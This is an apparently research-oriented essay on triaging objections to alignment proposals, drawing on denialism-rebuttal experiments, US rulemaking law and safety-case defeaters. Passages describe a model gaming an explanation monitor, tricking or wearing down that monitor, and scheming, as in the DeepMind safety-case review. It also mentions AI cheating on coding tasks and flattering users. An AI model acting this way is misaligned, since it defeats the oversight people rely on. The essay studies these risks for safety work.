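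Schmid and Betsch measured people's attitudes and intentions before and after the debate. The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. Participants who saw no reply ended up worse than those who saw one, by 0.49 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.57 on intentions. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and by convention a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

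Rebutting the content improved attitudes by 0.21 and intentions by 0.33, and exposing the denier's technique improved each by 0.31. Doing both brought no clear extra benefit. The replies reduced the damage, but in most of the experiments the audience still ended up less favorable to the vaccine, or to climate action, than it had started. When the denier went unanswered, the scores of people who already had little confidence in vaccines fell about 13 or 14 points further, on a 100-point scale, than those of people with high confidence.

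These results support Sabien's practical point that leaving an attack unanswered can be harmful. They are weaker evidence about what onlookers infer from silence. A reply gives the audience new facts or a new way of looking at the argument, and that alone could explain the benefit. The participants who saw no reply also hadn't watched an expert fail to answer, because no expert was there.

In three later experiments, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 students a mock television debate about the same invented vaccine. In some versions an advocate for science rebutted the denier, and in others all the advocates were present but stayed silent. The students became less favorable to the vaccine in all three experiments, but less so when an advocate replied. Whether anyone replied accounted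 for about 4 to 15 percent of the variation in opinion change that the other factors left unexplained. The lowest figure, for intentions in the smallest experiment, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers also varied the number of guests on each side, which roughly tests whether viewers inferred anything from the silence. Some students saw three advocates and three deniers, and others saw five advocates and one denier. If viewers reasoned that an expert with an answer would have spoken, five silent experts should have looked worse than three. The first experiment, with 101 students, showed a slight trend in that direction that could easily have been chance. The two larger ones, with nearly 400 students each, showed no clear sign of it. The test is imperfect because a five-to-one majority might also have reassured viewers and hidden any harm from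 the silence.

Warning the audience beforehand helped a little. In the two larger experiments, some students first read a short explanation of false balance, the practice of giving two sides equal weight when the evidence favors one. In both experiments, the warning reduced the damage to intentions and to confidence in the vaccine, but it reduced the damage to general attitudes in only one. It worked about equally well whether or not an advocate replied. The warning explained less than 4 percent of the variation, but a journalist could show the same text before any number of debates. A proposer might likewise tell readers at the top of a post that many comments will go unanswered, as one commenter suggested to Sabien. Nobody in these experiments read a warning about silence, so the effect of such a warning could be different.

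*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) uses the format most like a forum thread. In its four experiments, 3,226 American adults read invented social media conversations about the same vaccine or genetically modified food. When a politely worded denier went unanswered, attitudes fell by 0.52 to 0.54 standard deviations and intentions by 0.35 to 0.56. In the third experiment, which had 1,200 participants, a polite rebuttal left attitudes 0.41 standard deviations higher than no reply did, and intentions 0.37 higher. With an effect of 0.4, about 66 percent of the people who saw a reply would score above the average person who didn't, compared with 50 percent if the reply had no effect.

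A rebuttal full of insults, swearing and capital letters did nearly as well, at 0.32 and 0.31, though readers thought it less competent. In the same experiment, a polite denier lowered people's intentions more than a hostile one did, but only when nobody replied. Objections on alignment forums are usually polite, so readers have less reason to discount them for their tone.

A more recent trial found no benefit from replying. In *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025) recruited 470 German-speaking adults, just over half of whom had completed college or university. Four of the five groups watched a four-minute video in which a YouTuber claimed that medical science rests on lies. One of these groups learned that the video had no comments. The other three each read four comments praising the video and four attacking it,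 with facts in one group, personal insults in another and a mixture in the third. The fifth group watched a video about shining shoes.

The type of reply made no detectable difference to trust in scientists, belief in science or support for research funding. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.78 with no comments, 3.78 with insults and 3.85 with facts, although readers found the factual comments more trustworthy than the insulting ones. The audience already liked science and thought little of the YouTuber, so the video had done hardly any damage that a reply could repair. Till and colleagues also put praise beside every set of critical comments, which may have weakened the criticism, and they asked about science in general instead of a particular claim. The trial was large enough to detect a small-to-medium effect but could have missed a smaller one.

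### How far this applies to alignment debates

The audience in the vaccine experiments could not check the denier's claims, because all anyone can know about dysomeria is what the experimenters provide. A specialist reading an alignment thread can often judge an objection herself, so she probably learns less from the author's silence. The 2025 trial fits this expectation, although its participants liked science in general and were not specialists in the video's subject.

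Alignment threads also have readers much closer to the vaccine audience. Anyone can read LessWrong, and a newcomer may not know what inner alignment is, let alone whether a plan handles it. Specialists have the same difficulty outside their own area. A funder choosing between two proposals may understand the objections but have no time to work out answers, and may look at whether the author answered them.

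The difference between false claims and sincere objections seems more important. Every denier in these experiments was wrong, and the researchers had written a good reply for the advocates, whereas an alignment critic may be right. If so, the author can only concede, change the proposal or write something unconvincing, and none of the experiments shows how these compare with silence. The measured benefit of replying is therefore best read as the benefit of giving a good reply.

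Participants also saw only one exchange, with one or two arguments, and usually answered questions right afterwards. A proposer may face twenty objections from twenty people, and readers may return to the thread weeks later. None of the experiments told the audience why an advocate had said nothing. A more useful test for proposers would show everyone the same unanswered objection, but tell only some of them that the proposer was working through a long queue of objections. Any difference between the groups would come from how they interpreted the silence, because nobody would have seen a rebuttal.

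Until someone runs that test, Sabien's figure of 10 to 30 percent is reasonable for planning around a mixed audience. It is probably too high for a small group of specialists who know the author, and it could be too low for newcomers reading a popular objection they can't assess.

### A check before leaving a comment unanswered

In the invented case, a critic asked what would stop a model from learning to write explanations that score well instead of true ones. Suppose that comment is now at the top of the thread, the proposer has nineteen others to answer, and a full answer to this one would take an afternoon. The proposer can make a fair guess in a few minutes at how much harm silence would do, starting by considering who is reading.

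If 500 people will see the thread, Sabien's range implies that 50 to 150 of them will hold the silence against the proposer. The proposer should consider whose opinion matters. If the important readers are three colleagues who can assess the question themselves, the proposer can explain the problem to them directly and answer the comment later. If one of the readers is deciding whether to fund the work and relies on the thread to learn what is wrong with it, answering the comment may be worth an afternoon.

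The proposer should then consider what a stranger could learn about the workload from the thread. A stranger can count twenty comments but can't tell that answering them would take forty hours. Long replies to easier comments make the workload look manageable, as does a new post on another subject the next day. If readers have little reason to suspect an overload, they may be near the top of the table above, where silence leaves them 13 to 28 percent sure that a good answer exists. A believable note about the queue might raise that to 64 percent.

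Finally, the proposer can consider whether a one-line reply would change what onlookers infer. For a careful reader, that depends on whether an author without a good answer could have written the same line. Anyone can write "Good question, I'll think about it," but an author without an answer would find it harder to say which test would catch a false explanation and why the model couldn't pass it by pleasing the raters. Suppose 60 percent of authors with a good answer could write such a reply, and only 10 percent of the others could. A reader who was 70 percent confident that the author had a good answer should then become about 93 percent confident.

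A short answer can also look like an evasion, especially if it rejects the question's premise. Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, give the example of answering the creationist challenge "why are there still monkeys?" by explaining that humans and monkeys share an ancestor, which can sound like avoiding the question. They asked 505 Americans, about half of whom did not endorse evolution, to rate several brief replies. Both groups found literal explanations of the mistake clearer and more persuasive than analogies, such as asking why people descended from their grandparents still have cousins. This suggests that a proposer with room for one sentence should use it to name the mistaken assumption directly. The experiment can't show that a short reply is better than none, because participants only gave their opinion of the replies and nobody rated silence.

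A one-line reply may satisfy skimmers, because some of them notice only that a reply is missing. The proposer could write one under each of the twenty comments in forty minutes, at two minutes each. But if the proposer doesn't know what would stop the model from gaming its explanations, the readers who took silence to mean "no answer" were right, and a vague line would mislead them.

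## Choosing which objections to answer first

The proposer in the invented case has twenty comments, and by the workload model above, answering them all would take about forty hours. Triage means sorting the objections by what an answer would achieve and how long it would take, then answering in that order. Sorting twenty comments takes perhaps an hour. Suppose the proposer does this and has ten hours left for answers.

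1. Restate each objection as a claim that could be true or false. "What stops the model from learning to write explanations that score well instead of true ones?" becomes "The model will learn to write false explanations that score well."
2. Merge duplicates, and split any comment that makes several claims.
3. Mark which load-bearing claim each objection touches, meaning a claim whose failure would bring down the proposal or most of its value. The invented scheme has at least three: that plain language can express the model's real reasons, that the second model can recognize a true explanation, and that blocking badly explained actions prevents harm.
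4. Estimate the hours needed to settle the objection, which means finding out whether it is right. Writing the result up for onlookers takes extra time.
5. Rank the objections.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts public comments on its proposed rules in much the same way. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes how staff members group form letters and divide long comments into parts. They match each part to the section of the rule that would change if the agency agreed with it, so that the specialist responsible for that section can reply. The agency often hires contractors for this work, and they sometimes misunderstand a comment or match it to the wrong section.

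A proposer can make the same mistakes when restating objections, and has a motive to weaken them because weaker objections are easier to answer. Posting the restated list lets critics correct it before anyone spends hours answering the wrong claim.

### Two aims, two rankings

A proposer may answer an objection to find out whether the proposal is wrong, or to correct what onlookers believe. Which objections to answer first depends on the aim.

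For finding out whether the proposal is wrong, the priority of an objection is:

*p* · *s* / *h*

Here *p* is the chance that the objection is sound, *s* is the share of the proposal's value that would be lost if it is, and *h* is the number of hours needed to settle it. The product *p* · *s* is the expected loss from the objection, as a share of the proposal's value. Dividing by *h* gives the expected loss examined per hour of work.

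Suppose the twenty comments reduce to eight distinct claims. The numbers are the proposer's guesses.

| Objection, restated | *p* | *s* | *h* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second model sees only the explanation, so it can't compare it with the action | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The filter will block many harmless actions that the model explains clumsily | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| The model can slip in text that tricks the second model into giving a high score | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
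| The model will learn to write false explanations that score well | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Human raters won't understand specialist actions | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| A blocked model will rephrase its explanation until the action passes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Plain language can't express a capable model's real reasons | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.02 |
| The scheme won't make the model honest in everything it does | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

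Working down the list, the proposer settles the first five objections in 8 hours and 45 minutes. The next needs three hours, so it doesn't fit. (The four hours for false explanations cover an argument and a small test with planted falsehoods, not full experiments.)

The complaint about false alarms ranks above the objection about plain language, even though the complaint would reduce the scheme's value by at most a tenth and the objection could destroy the whole scheme. The complaint is five times as likely to be right and takes a tenth of the time to settle. Those two factors would give it fifty times the priority, but the plain-language objection's tenfold higher *s* reduces that to five times.

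The last objection scores zero because the critic correctly says that the scheme wouldn't make the model honest in everything, but the proposer never claimed it would. Someone trying to correct onlookers could still answer this objection first. They could rank objections by the number of readers whose false belief a reply would correct, divided by the hours needed to write it. If 40 readers have picked up the misunderstanding and would notice a six-minute reply, that is 400 readers an hour. Four hours spent answering the objection about false explanations might correct 60 readers, or 15 an hour. The plain-language objection might be at the bottom of the thread, where almost nobody has read it, so a reply would correct few readers.

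If an objection turns out to be sound, correcting onlookers means telling them that it is sound. A proposer who chooses which objections to answer first by counting only the readers who might be won over is promoting the proposal.

Combining the two rankings into one score would require deciding how many readers' misunderstandings must be corrected to matter as much as a given flaw in the proposal, and I doubt anyone could defend a figure. Setting aside a fixed amount of time for onlookers is easier. In the example, 15 of the remaining 75 minutes would be enough to answer the misunderstanding and write a couple of other short replies.

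### When a possibly fatal objection should move up

If the proposer settles the plain-language objection first, the remaining five hours are best used to settle the objection about false explanations and the two shortest ones. The proposer then examines a total expected loss of 0.43 instead of 0.55, which is about a fifth less. These totals are approximate because two sound objections may destroy the same part of the value. Whether moving the fatal objection up is worth this modest reduction depends on what will happen to the proposal next.

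If people are only exploring the idea and the fatal objection turns out to be sound, any work they did on the scheme before finding out was wasted. If the objection has a one-in-ten chance of being sound, spending five hours checking it saves time on average once more than 50 hours of further work depend on the answer. A researcher about to spend the summer building the scheme should therefore settle the objection first, while someone who has posted a rough idea to see what people think can leave it unanswered.

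If a company is about to use the scheme, *s* is the wrong measure of the possible harm. Its maximum is 1, which represents the loss of all the proposal's value, but a safety scheme that fails in use can do far more harm than that because people were relying on it. If the harm is eight times the scheme's value, the objection's priority rises from 0.02 to 0.16, equal to the highest in the table. Eight is a very low multiplier for a system that could cause a catastrophe. Nor does a ten-hour budget justify leaving the objection unanswered. The company should postpone the launch until somebody has settled the objection, or state openly why it accepts the doubt.

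A brief first look can also help. The proposer might spend the leftover hour looking for an easy reason why the plain-language objection fails. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the objection then looks stronger, raising *p* to 0.3, and that otherwise *p* falls to about 0.03. If *p* rises, the remaining four hours of work have a priority of 0.075, higher than that of the objection about false explanations. If *p* falls, the proposer can drop the objection with better reason. It makes sense to do this before starting on the four-hour job, while the result can still change the plan.

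### The test for comments that US agencies must answer

American regulators have had to choose which objections to answer for decades, and courts review their choices. Federal law requires an agency to consider public comments on a proposed rule but doesn't explicitly require it to reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts have long expected a reply as part of reasoned decision-making. In 2015 the Supreme Court described responding to "significant comments" as a procedural duty.

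The Ninth Circuit's *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), an unpublished decision from August, repeats the usual test, under which a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require the agency to change its proposal. The United Auto Workers had asked the EPA to revise the orders it issues to chemical manufacturers, but the agency had not proposed changing the regulations on those orders. The EPA replied in one sentence that the request was outside the scope of the rule, and the court agreed that it did not have to discuss the substance. Proposers in alignment debates can likewise answer an out-of-scope objection with one sentence explaining why they won't discuss it further.

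Levin lists other comments that agencies may leave unanswered, including those that are obscurely stated, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. In the terms used above, the test is mostly about *s*. An agency has to respond if a relevant comment would change the rule, and it can't refuse because the answer would take too long. Agencies can live with this because they have staff, contractors and, for most major rules, two or three years. A proposer with ten hours could use the test as a filter before ranking. In the example it removes only the misunderstanding about honesty, so the proposer still has to choose among the other seven. (Some people defend much harsher filtering.)

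The test is also hard to apply. Levin describes a Treasury regulation on tax deductions for landowners who give up development rights for conservation. A land conservancy warned that a provision on sharing the proceeds of a later sale might deter donors. One appeals court ruled that the Treasury's answer was too brief. Another held that the comment needed no answer, because it expressed general concern and did not explain its connection to the provision. Both courts wrote several pages on the question, and Levin could not readily say which had the better argument. Proposers and critics who have no judge to decide between them should expect to disagree at least as often as the courts do.

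An agency that fails to answer one significant comment can have its whole plan suspended. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court majority suspended a federal air-pollution plan because the agency had not given a reasoned response to one concern. Industry commenters had said the plan might not be cost-effective if it covered fewer states, and legal disputes then removed about half of the 23 states. The four dissenting justices found only one comment, among a huge number of filings, that had raised the problem, and they thought even that one was ambiguous. They also doubted that the omission had affected the agency's decision. Levin cites critics who think the ruling lets courts block needed regulation over minor gaps in an explanation.

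A court that finds one objection unanswered doesn't always reject the whole decision. The D.C. Circuit (2021) rejected all but one challenge to a Federal Communications Commission order on the use of the 6 GHz radio band. The Commission had failed to respond adequately to broadcasters who wanted part of the band reserved for mobile licensees, so the court sent that point back for further explanation. Onlookers could treat alignment proposals the same way. An unanswered objection to one part is a reason to ask about that part, but usually not to reject the rest.

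Agencies also receive thousands of copies of the same letter. The EPA tells the public that commenting "is not a vote", and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. A proposer should count ten comments making the same point as one objection when judging whether the proposal is wrong. But the repetition does show that more readers hold the belief, which matters for correcting onlookers.

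*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) summarizes research finding that mass comments from individuals tend to contain little new information, while organized interests submit enormous documents that seem intended to fill the record for later lawsuits. If every point in such a document needs an answer, well-funded groups gain by making it longer. The exception for buried comments reduces that advantage. Alignment proposers could adopt it too, as long as they say so and invite the critic to raise the buried point directly.

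### Defeaters and residual doubts

Safety engineers have a stricter system, because somebody will rely on what they approve. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers use the term "defeaters" for doubts and objections that challenge the validity of a case's claims, arguments or evidence (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024). Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building these cases, includes a systematic search for defeaters, partly to counter the tendency of people writing a case to look for confirmation.

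*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an argument that an AI system would not give dangerous help to cyberattackers. In the paper's account, the team must either refute each defeater, sustain it and change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt after assessing the risk. Until then, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe.

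All the defeaters have to be dealt with eventually, so the order only determines how soon the team finds a serious problem. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would require restructuring the argument or making wide changes to the system. Barrett and colleagues rank only the rest by a score:

(probability + impact) / effort

Each term can be weighted. Probability is the chance that the defeater is right, and impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the safety claim. The example concerns a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. One defeater is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks. The other is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With invented inputs, the detection defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6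 = 1.38, and the shutdown defeater scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85.

I think adding probability to impact is a mistake, because an objection that is almost certainly right about something trivial gets a high score. Multiplying them avoids this. In the example, multiplication gives scores of about 0.10 and 0.02, which keeps the order the same but puts the doubt about detection ahead by a factor of four instead of 1.6. Barrett and colleagues noticed that their impact figures were about ten times smaller than their probabilities and advised teams to test how much the choice of weights affects the ranking.

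Their rule about logic would put the plain-language objection at the top of the invented proposer's list, whatever its score. They argue that if a defeater high in the argument turns out to be right, the team may have to rebuild everything below it, wasting any work already done there. The same reasoning underlies the 50-hour calculation above, but here it applies to people who have committed to answering every objection.

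Barrett and colleagues say that before experts accept a residual doubt, they should consider how bad the harm would be and how likely. They admit that this may be impossible for the doubt about detection, since nobody can assess an attack that nobody has yet imagined. Small doubts also add up. For one seven-component fragment of the case, they calculated that 95 percent confidence overall requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, so a case with backup arguments could need less confidence in each.

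Google DeepMind left this step out of a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports that DeepMind listed defeaters, or reasons its argument might fail, and called them important, but said the case would still hold in the near future. DeepMind did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable, so the reviewers had to infer that it had accepted the defeaters as residual risks. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the defeaters, and the reviewers were unsure whether the safety case had informed a deployment decision or was only exploratory research.

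The reviewers also challenged a claim that DeepMind's argument depends on, that a misaligned AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops human employees from doing severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which nobody involved had been stealthy. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

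How much this weakens the claim depends on what "severe harm" means, which the safety case had not defined. The reviewers chose their own thresholds, including a loss of more than $1 billion. The CrowdStrike accident meets that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but the Knight Capital accident does not. Elsewhere DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and neither accident clearly meets that standard. Restating the objection as a precise claim would have revealed the missing definition early. Even so, one qualifying accident is enough to show that ordinary oversight can let through a very damaging change.

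*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with fields for the reason it was included or dismissed, the assumptions behind that judgment and the severity if it is right. The record matters most when the team dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption changes. For the plain-language objection, the invented proposer might write:

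Plain language may be unable to express a capable model's real reasons, in which case the scheme fails completely. I put the chance of this at 10 percent. Settling the question would take about five hours, so I am leaving it open while the scheme is only an idea, and will return to it before anyone builds or uses the scheme.

This takes five minutes, and critics who think 10 percent is too low now have a number to dispute.

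*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, in which a fictional robotics firm wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The team considered the danger that the agent might scheme. Checking whether they understood the safety argument well enough led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. The decision-maker also keeps a list of what they do not understand and whether it matters. No real firm has yet had to make a decision this way, so the trial can't show whether managers under commercial pressure would keep such a list honestly.

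### How triage goes wrong

Proposers often answer the weakest critics. The formula can encourage this, since dividing by hours favors quick answers, and a tired proposer will tend to underestimate *s* for a hard objection. Agencies seem to have a similar habit. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important US regulations, found that requests to clarify wording led to changes more than half the time, and substantive comments much less often. This doesn't prove avoidance, since wording may deserve changing more often. The sign of avoidance in a proposer is a thread with many replies and a proposal that has changed only in its phrasing. Adding up *p* · *s* separately for the answered and unanswered objections makes the problem easier to see. In the example, the five answered objections total 0.55 and the two unanswered ones total 0.19. If those totals were reversed, the proposer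 would have spent ten hours on the easy objections.

Proposers can also end up ranking objections by votes or status. A proposer who starts at the top of a thread lets the earliest voters decide what to examine. Gehrke and Paz report that EPA lawyers check comments for litigious language, in case the commenters might sue, and Levin cites a finding that officials pay the most attention to industry and other experienced participants. This is prudent for an agency that can lose in court, but an alignment proposer who answers a famous researcher's vague doubt before a newcomer's specific counterexample learns less about the proposal. A sign of this problem is that the replies follow the order of the votes or of the critics' reputations. A colleague can test for it by copying the restated claims into a document without names or scores and ranking them again. Votes are still useful for estimating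 how many onlookers hold a belief.

The most serious mistake is to let the proposer alone decide which claims are load-bearing. Proposers know their schemes best, but they have already decided that the schemes work. The signs of this mistake are that the proposer can't answer any of the objections marked "minor", or that critics keep saying the proposal depends on something missing from the list of load-bearing claims. The guesses for *p* are just as easy to skew. The plain-language objection is near the bottom of the table at 0.1 and ties with the objection about human raters at 0.2, while a critic who guessed 0.5 would have it tied with false alarms for second place.

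The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend that outsiders judge the risks and the weakest parts of a case before reading the developer's own assessment, and that members of a review team work separately before comparing notes. Their review took six people a total of about four person-months, which is far too long for a forum post. A quicker version is to give one skeptical colleague the eight restated claims and ask for *p* and *s* without showing the proposer's figures. This might take half an hour, and asking critics which of their own objections matters most would take even less. Where the colleague's figure and the proposer's differ by a factor of five or more, the proposer should use the higher one until somebody has explained the difference.

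## Answering many objections and stopping without conceding

Triage leaves some objections unanswered, and the hypothetical proposer's next post will attract more. A proposer who can't keep up can ask critics for their strongest objection, link to an earlier answer, argue at length with one critic, or stop replying. The hours below are guesses for this hypothetical case, where replying once to each of twenty comments would take 20 hours.

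| Method | Proposer's time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the strongest objection and answer that | 1 hour | The other nineteen |
| Write a standing answer and link to it | 6 hours, then 3 minutes per use | Objections that differ from the one it answers |
| Argue at length with one critic | 10 hours or more | Other critics, and evidence that appears later |
| Stop and say why | 5 minutes | Whether the objections are right |

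### Asking for the strongest objection

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk at around 5 percent, responded with a long post, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He went through the podcast's claims in order because he had seen people complain that optimists ignored the pessimists' specific arguments.

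Yudkowsky commented that Pope's post was "kinda long". He asked which part was "the strongest foot" Pope could put forward, if he had time for only one as a sample of whether the post would stand up to a reply. He also wondered why Pope had responded to an off-the-cuff podcast rather than Yudkowsky's more detailed writing.

Pope was most confident in the part on self-improvement, where he thought Yudkowsky was simply wrong, but he most wanted an answer to the part on evolution. He warned that the evolution discussion was much longer, showed where it began and ended, and let Yudkowsky choose between the two.

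The evolution argument matters more to the wider dispute. Yudkowsky often points out that natural selection optimized humans for passing on their genes, yet humans came to want other things, such as ice cream. He expects AI training to miss its intended goals in a similar way. Pope replied that evolution could shape only how people learn and what they find rewarding, whereas training acts directly on an AI's values. He compared instilling specific values through evolution to landing a plane at a particular airport while controlling only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff.

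Yudkowsky answered the part about self-improvement, saying that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He said he had meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope said it hadn't occurred to him that anyone would compare a person's lifelong learning with a single run of a trained model. He thanked Yudkowsky, added the correction to his post, and explained there why he thought the corrected argument was wrong too.

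Elsewhere in the comments, Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who wanted to engage with his ideas should pick one item from his long list of reasons for pessimism. Pope had already done so in an earlier post, where he chose the item about evolution.

A brief reply can evidently damage an author's credibility too, since some readers thought Yudkowsky's request was dismissive. One said that alignment researchers complain that nobody engages with their ideas, yet Pope had done the work of engaging. Another thought Yudkowsky was implying that his time was worth much more than Pope's, and that he should have asked privately. A third, who had donated to MIRI and mostly shared Yudkowsky's fears, was disappointed enough to slightly lower their estimate of the probability of doom.

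Yudkowsky's defenders said that he had already argued at length with many critics, that nobody has to engage with everyone, and that answering one chosen point is better than answering none. One thought that asking publicly for the strongest point put less pressure on Pope, because any reader could suggest one. Another respected Pope's direct answer more than the complaints about manners, and noted that it had led to some clarification.

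The defenders seem right about the request itself. With two short comments, Yudkowsky got a misreading corrected in a post that many people were reading. His remark about length added nothing to the request.

### What one answer shows about the rest

Suppose a critic writes a post containing ten objections, and a reader initially thinks the critic is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each objection has a 60 percent chance of being sound if the critic is careful and a 20 percent chance if the critic is careless. Someone then picks an objection at random and refutes it.

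By Bayes' rule, the chance that the critic is careful falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. The chance that any given one of the other nine objections is sound falls from 40 percent to 33 percent, but the chance that at least one of them is sound is still 91 percent.

The reader learns more if the critic chooses the objection, but mostly about the critic and very little about whether the proposal survives. Suppose a careful critic chooses a sound objection 90 percent of the time and a careless critic does so half the time. If the chosen objection fails, the chance that the critic is careful falls from 50 percent to 17 percent. But if the other nine objections are as likely to be sound as before, the chance that at least one of them is sound is still 89 percent.

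This calculation treats the objections as independent. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, refuting one can refute the rest. Pope's objections didn't all share one mistaken assumption. He misread a spoken remark about self-improvement, but his argument about evolution doesn't depend on that remark.

The word "strongest" also caused some trouble, because Pope took it to mean the objection he was surest of, which wasn't the one he cared about most. In the triage formula, he offered the objection with the highest *p*, although another might have had a much higher *s*. A better question is "Which of your objections would do the most damage if you're right?" A proposer with two hours could ask for that objection and for the one the critic is surest of.

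### Answering once and linking

A proposer who keeps hearing the same objection can write one good answer and link to it. If the answer takes six hours to write, each link takes three minutes to find and post, and a separate reply would take an hour each time, the proposer saves time overall from the seventh use. If one critic in three responds with a version of the objection that the answer doesn't cover, and that version needs an hour-long reply, the proposer saves time from the tenth use.

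Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, answered objections on a large scale for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book for general readers. Each chapter has a web page that answers common questions. According to *Resources for Introduction*, readers aren't meant to read these pages from end to end, but to look up their own objection, and they can submit a question if something important is missing. Few proposers could copy the method in full, because assembling the material took what MIRI calls a "herculean effort" by its communications staff.

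The supplements are also written for readers who have the book. *Resources for Chapter 1* leaves out three basic questions, including whether machines can become smarter than humans, because the chapter covers them. A critic who is sent only the link will therefore miss part of the answer. This will happen often because, as one contributor to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* pointed out, most conversations about a book are with people who haven't read it.

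Some reviewers who noticed the supplements were still unpersuaded. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, mentioned the "extensive online resources to address objections" but thought the central thesis remained unproven. The book moved another reviewer, in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, toward worrying about human extinction. This reviewer remained unconvinced on some points, and found the arguments for them in both the book and the supplement too weak.

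Some critics objected to the choice of which objections to answer. In her 2025 review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complained that the book spends two sentences of its introduction on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. She thought the whole case depended on this idea. After seeing an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that it didn't, but she still disagreed. Collier noted that the book answers five objections to the claim that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, for example that humans might be useful to it or might make good pets. People had been raising all five since 2008. Authors tend to prepare answers to the objections they have heard most often, which may not be the ones that current critics find most important.

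In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) said they wanted to engage with people who thought their company, Mechanize, would help destroy the world, but found "no standard argument to respond to". They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one, and also used its supplements. One supplement lists six kinds of bad behavior by AI systems, such as cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, as signs that AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that all six are recognizably human. The supplement had given them specific claims to quote and dispute, but their reply gave Yudkowsky and Soares a new objection to answer.

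A standing answer also represents only the people who accept it. According to Collier, most researchers who worry about AI have important disagreements with MIRI, and many doubt that a single AI would rapidly outgrow all human control. Refuting the book would not refute their arguments, and they can't answer a critic by linking to a case they don't believe.

The supplements didn't end individual replies either. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, responded to a review by a philosophy blogger, which he considered thoughtful and thought deserved its own answer.

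People often resent being given a link instead of an answer. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the proposer's side in *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016). When somebody tells him that a smart enough AI would realize paper clips are silly and choose compassion instead, he wants to reply that others have surely raised this in fifty years of thinking about machine ethics, and that a search will find the answer, but he knows that many people find such replies annoying. One of his readers described the critic's experience of reading the hundred-page article, still disagreeing for the same reasons, and asking in vain for a link that addresses the actual point.

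Another of Alexander's readers wrote an introduction to high-frequency trading and found that informed people kept using it to correct newcomers. This reader suspected that when people in a field won't provide a link, there is nothing to read. That isn't always true, because someone who has heard a question hundreds of times may just be tired of it. But linking to the right paragraph and stating the answer in a sentence takes a couple of minutes and removes the suspicion. In the invented case, the proposer could write, "The second model also sees the action, so it can catch this kind of mismatch. Section 2 gives an example."

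### Long exchanges

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, which didn't persuade Yudkowsky. When Pope's post appeared, a defender cited these conversations to justify Yudkowsky answering so little of it. The defender argued that Yudkowsky had already debated at length with people whose views were broadly similar to Pope's, and was unlikely to learn much from one more critic.

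Another reader objected that there was newer evidence, especially an experiment that built human feedback into a language model's training from the start. The reader claimed this showed that people could align AI to any goal they wanted but, when challenged, admitted to making some inferences. After several more comments, the participants agreed that they differed mainly over how far results from current language models would apply to more dangerous systems. They still disagreed, but the exchange had given anyone continuing the argument a question to start from.

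Agreement on such a question, often called a crux, can save later critics a lot of repetition. The MIRI conversations left Yudkowsky unconvinced, but they could still help later critics in this way if someone extracted the cruxes. A busy critic is unlikely to read a long transcript to find out whether it contains an answer.

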